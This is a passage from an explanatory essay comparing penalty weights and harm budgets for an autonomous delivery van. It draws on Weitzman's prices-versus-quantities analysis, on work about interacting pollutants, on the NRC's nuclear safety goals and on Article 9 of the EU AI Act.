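If ω is negative, reducing one pollutant makes reducing the other cheaper. If ω is positive, it makes it dearer. The regulator knows m and ω but not θ. The benefit of reducing each pollutant by q is aq − (b/2)q². Taxes on both pollutants do better than limits on both if

b < m + ω.

The following case uses invented numbers, with a = 30 and m = b = 2. For a single pollutant, a tax and a limit would do equally well, so only the interaction matters. The regulator expects θ to be 0, but it turns out to be 3.

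| Reducing one pollutant makes the other (invented) | Ideal reduction of each | Reduction under limits | Reduction under taxes | Loss from limits | Loss from taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper to reduce (ω = −1) | 9 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| No different (ω = 0) | 6.75 | 7.5 | 6 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Dearer to reduce (ω = 1) | 5.4 | 6 | 5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

When making one reduction lowers the cost of the other, a firm that does less of one finds the other more expensive and does less of that too, so the tax leads to a large error. When making one reduction raises the cost of the other, doing less of one makes the other cheaper, which steadies the firm's response.

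Taxing one pollutant and limiting the other can work better than taxing both or limiting both, even when the two pollutants have identical costs and benefits. With m = 2 and ω = −1, this mixture is best when b is between about 0.86 and 2. The limit on one pollutant stops the firm from changing both at once. If reducing one pollutant makes the other more expensive to reduce, the mixture is never best.

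Ambec and Coria also work out the case where the regulator doesn't know which way the interaction goes, with ω equally likely to be positive or negative and nothing else unknown. With m = 2 and ω equal to 1 or −1, limits on both are best if b is above 2, and taxes on both are best if b is below about 0.97. Between those values, the regulator should tax one and limit the other.

The condition b < m + ω applies only when the surprise raises the cost of reducing both pollutants. If the surprise raises one cost and lowers the other by the same amount, the condition becomes b < m − ω, and the interaction has the opposite effect. A regulator therefore needs to know what kind of surprise to expect as well as how the pollutants interact.

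### How far the analogy holds

A penalty weight works like a tax on emissions, and a budget works like a limit on them. The van's training procedure corresponds to the firm, and lost deliveries to the firm's costs. In a more difficult district, a fixed weight lets harm rise, while a budget lets deliveries fall instead. Under Weitzman's test, the choice depends on whether extra close calls become worse as they accumulate. If the tenth is as bad as the first, that favours a weight, but if danger above some level would be intolerable, a budget is safer.

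The formulas assume smooth curves, but the van's harms change in jumps. Weitzman notes that prices control quantities badly when costs rise in straight lines with a few kinks, because a tiny error in the price can move the firm from one end of a line to the other. In the same way, the van switched to Slow when its weights rose from 9 to 11. Limits have an advantage in such cases, whichever way the harms interact.

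The analogy also weakens if the designer can keep changing the weights or budgets. Weitzman points out that the choice between prices and quantities wouldn't matter if planners could adjust them continually and producers responded at once. The multiplier update comes fairly close to these conditions during training, so the comparison matters most after deployment, when the weights or budgets stay fixed while the streets change.

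Taxes have another advantage that doesn't apply to a single van. When many firms face the same tax, those that can reduce pollution cheaply reduce it more. A fleet operator could get the same benefit by setting a single budget for all its vans, since they would share one multiplier, but some districts might then have more close calls than others.

According to *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, separate limits on two pollutants can be more efficient than limits that can be traded for each other at a fixed rate, even if that rate matches the expected benefits. The equivalent trade between harm budgets would be to limit, for example, 3P + R instead of P and R separately. When the benefit of reducing one pollutant doesn't depend on the level of the other, tradable limits are never the best choice among prices, separate limits and tradable limits. Unequal shadow prices are therefore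 a reason to review a set of limits, but they don't prove that the limits should be merged.

### Separate goals for deaths from nuclear accidents

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has separate goals for two kinds of death. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) traces them to the period after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The final policy statement of 1986 has two numerical objectives:

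- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Both objectives use existing risks as a baseline, and neither requires anyone to say how many cancer deaths are as bad as one prompt death. Because cancer kills more Americans than accidents do, the same percentage allows a higher risk of cancer. Both also limit the risk to individuals, so a plant near a city can meet them and still be expected to cause more deaths than a remote one. The NRC's advisory committee made this point about the cancer objective in 1985. It also supported limiting any single issue or type of accident to about a tenth of the risk allowed by any objective.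 The Quantitative Risk Norm similarly divides its limits among incidents.

Early versions of the policy combined limits with prices. The advisory committee's 1980 proposal set an upper limit and a lower goal for each risk, and then required further improvements if they were cheap enough. Later versions put the price on the total radiation dose received by everyone exposed, measured in person-rem.

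| Version | Price for avoiding harm | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee, 1980 | $1 million per delayed cancer death, $5 million per early death | Improvements beyond the required level of safety |
| Proposed policy, 1982 | $1,000 per person-rem | Improvements beyond the numerical guidelines |
| Trial policy, 1983 | $1,000 per person-rem | Mainly plants that missed a goal |
| Final policy, 1986 | None | |

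Under the 1980 proposal, plants still had a reason to reduce harms already within their limits. The committee explicitly priced an early death at five times a delayed one, and gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. The 1983 version dropped the incentive for plants that met all the goals. By 1986 the committee worried that cost-benefit analysis would dominate safety decisions, and the final statement left the price out.

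The goals are less binding than the van's budgets. An NRC staff paper explains that the policy statement was not a regulation, although it influenced the guidelines the agency uses to decide whether existing plants need improvements. Staff found some earlier decisions generally consistent with the 1983 goals, but cautioned that this finding depended on how they applied the goals and treated the uncertainties, which are large for accidents that have hardly ever happened.

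### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to identify and manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The remaining risk from each hazard must be acceptable, and so must the overall remaining risk. Providers must also test their systems against metrics and probability thresholds that they have set beforehand.

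The Act originally scheduled these duties to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date by up to 16 months.

Article 9 doesn't define acceptable risk in numbers. A provider could satisfy the part about individual hazards with a budget for each one, but judging the overall risk requires some way of combining them. Suppose the van had to meet a similar rule (road vehicles mostly come under separate legislation). Its developer might find 4 close calls of each kind per 1,000 km acceptable when considering each figure separately. But the developer would need at least a rough trade-off rate between pedestrians and the drivers behind to decide whether the two figures together were acceptable, and whether 3 of one kind and 5 of the other would be better or worse.
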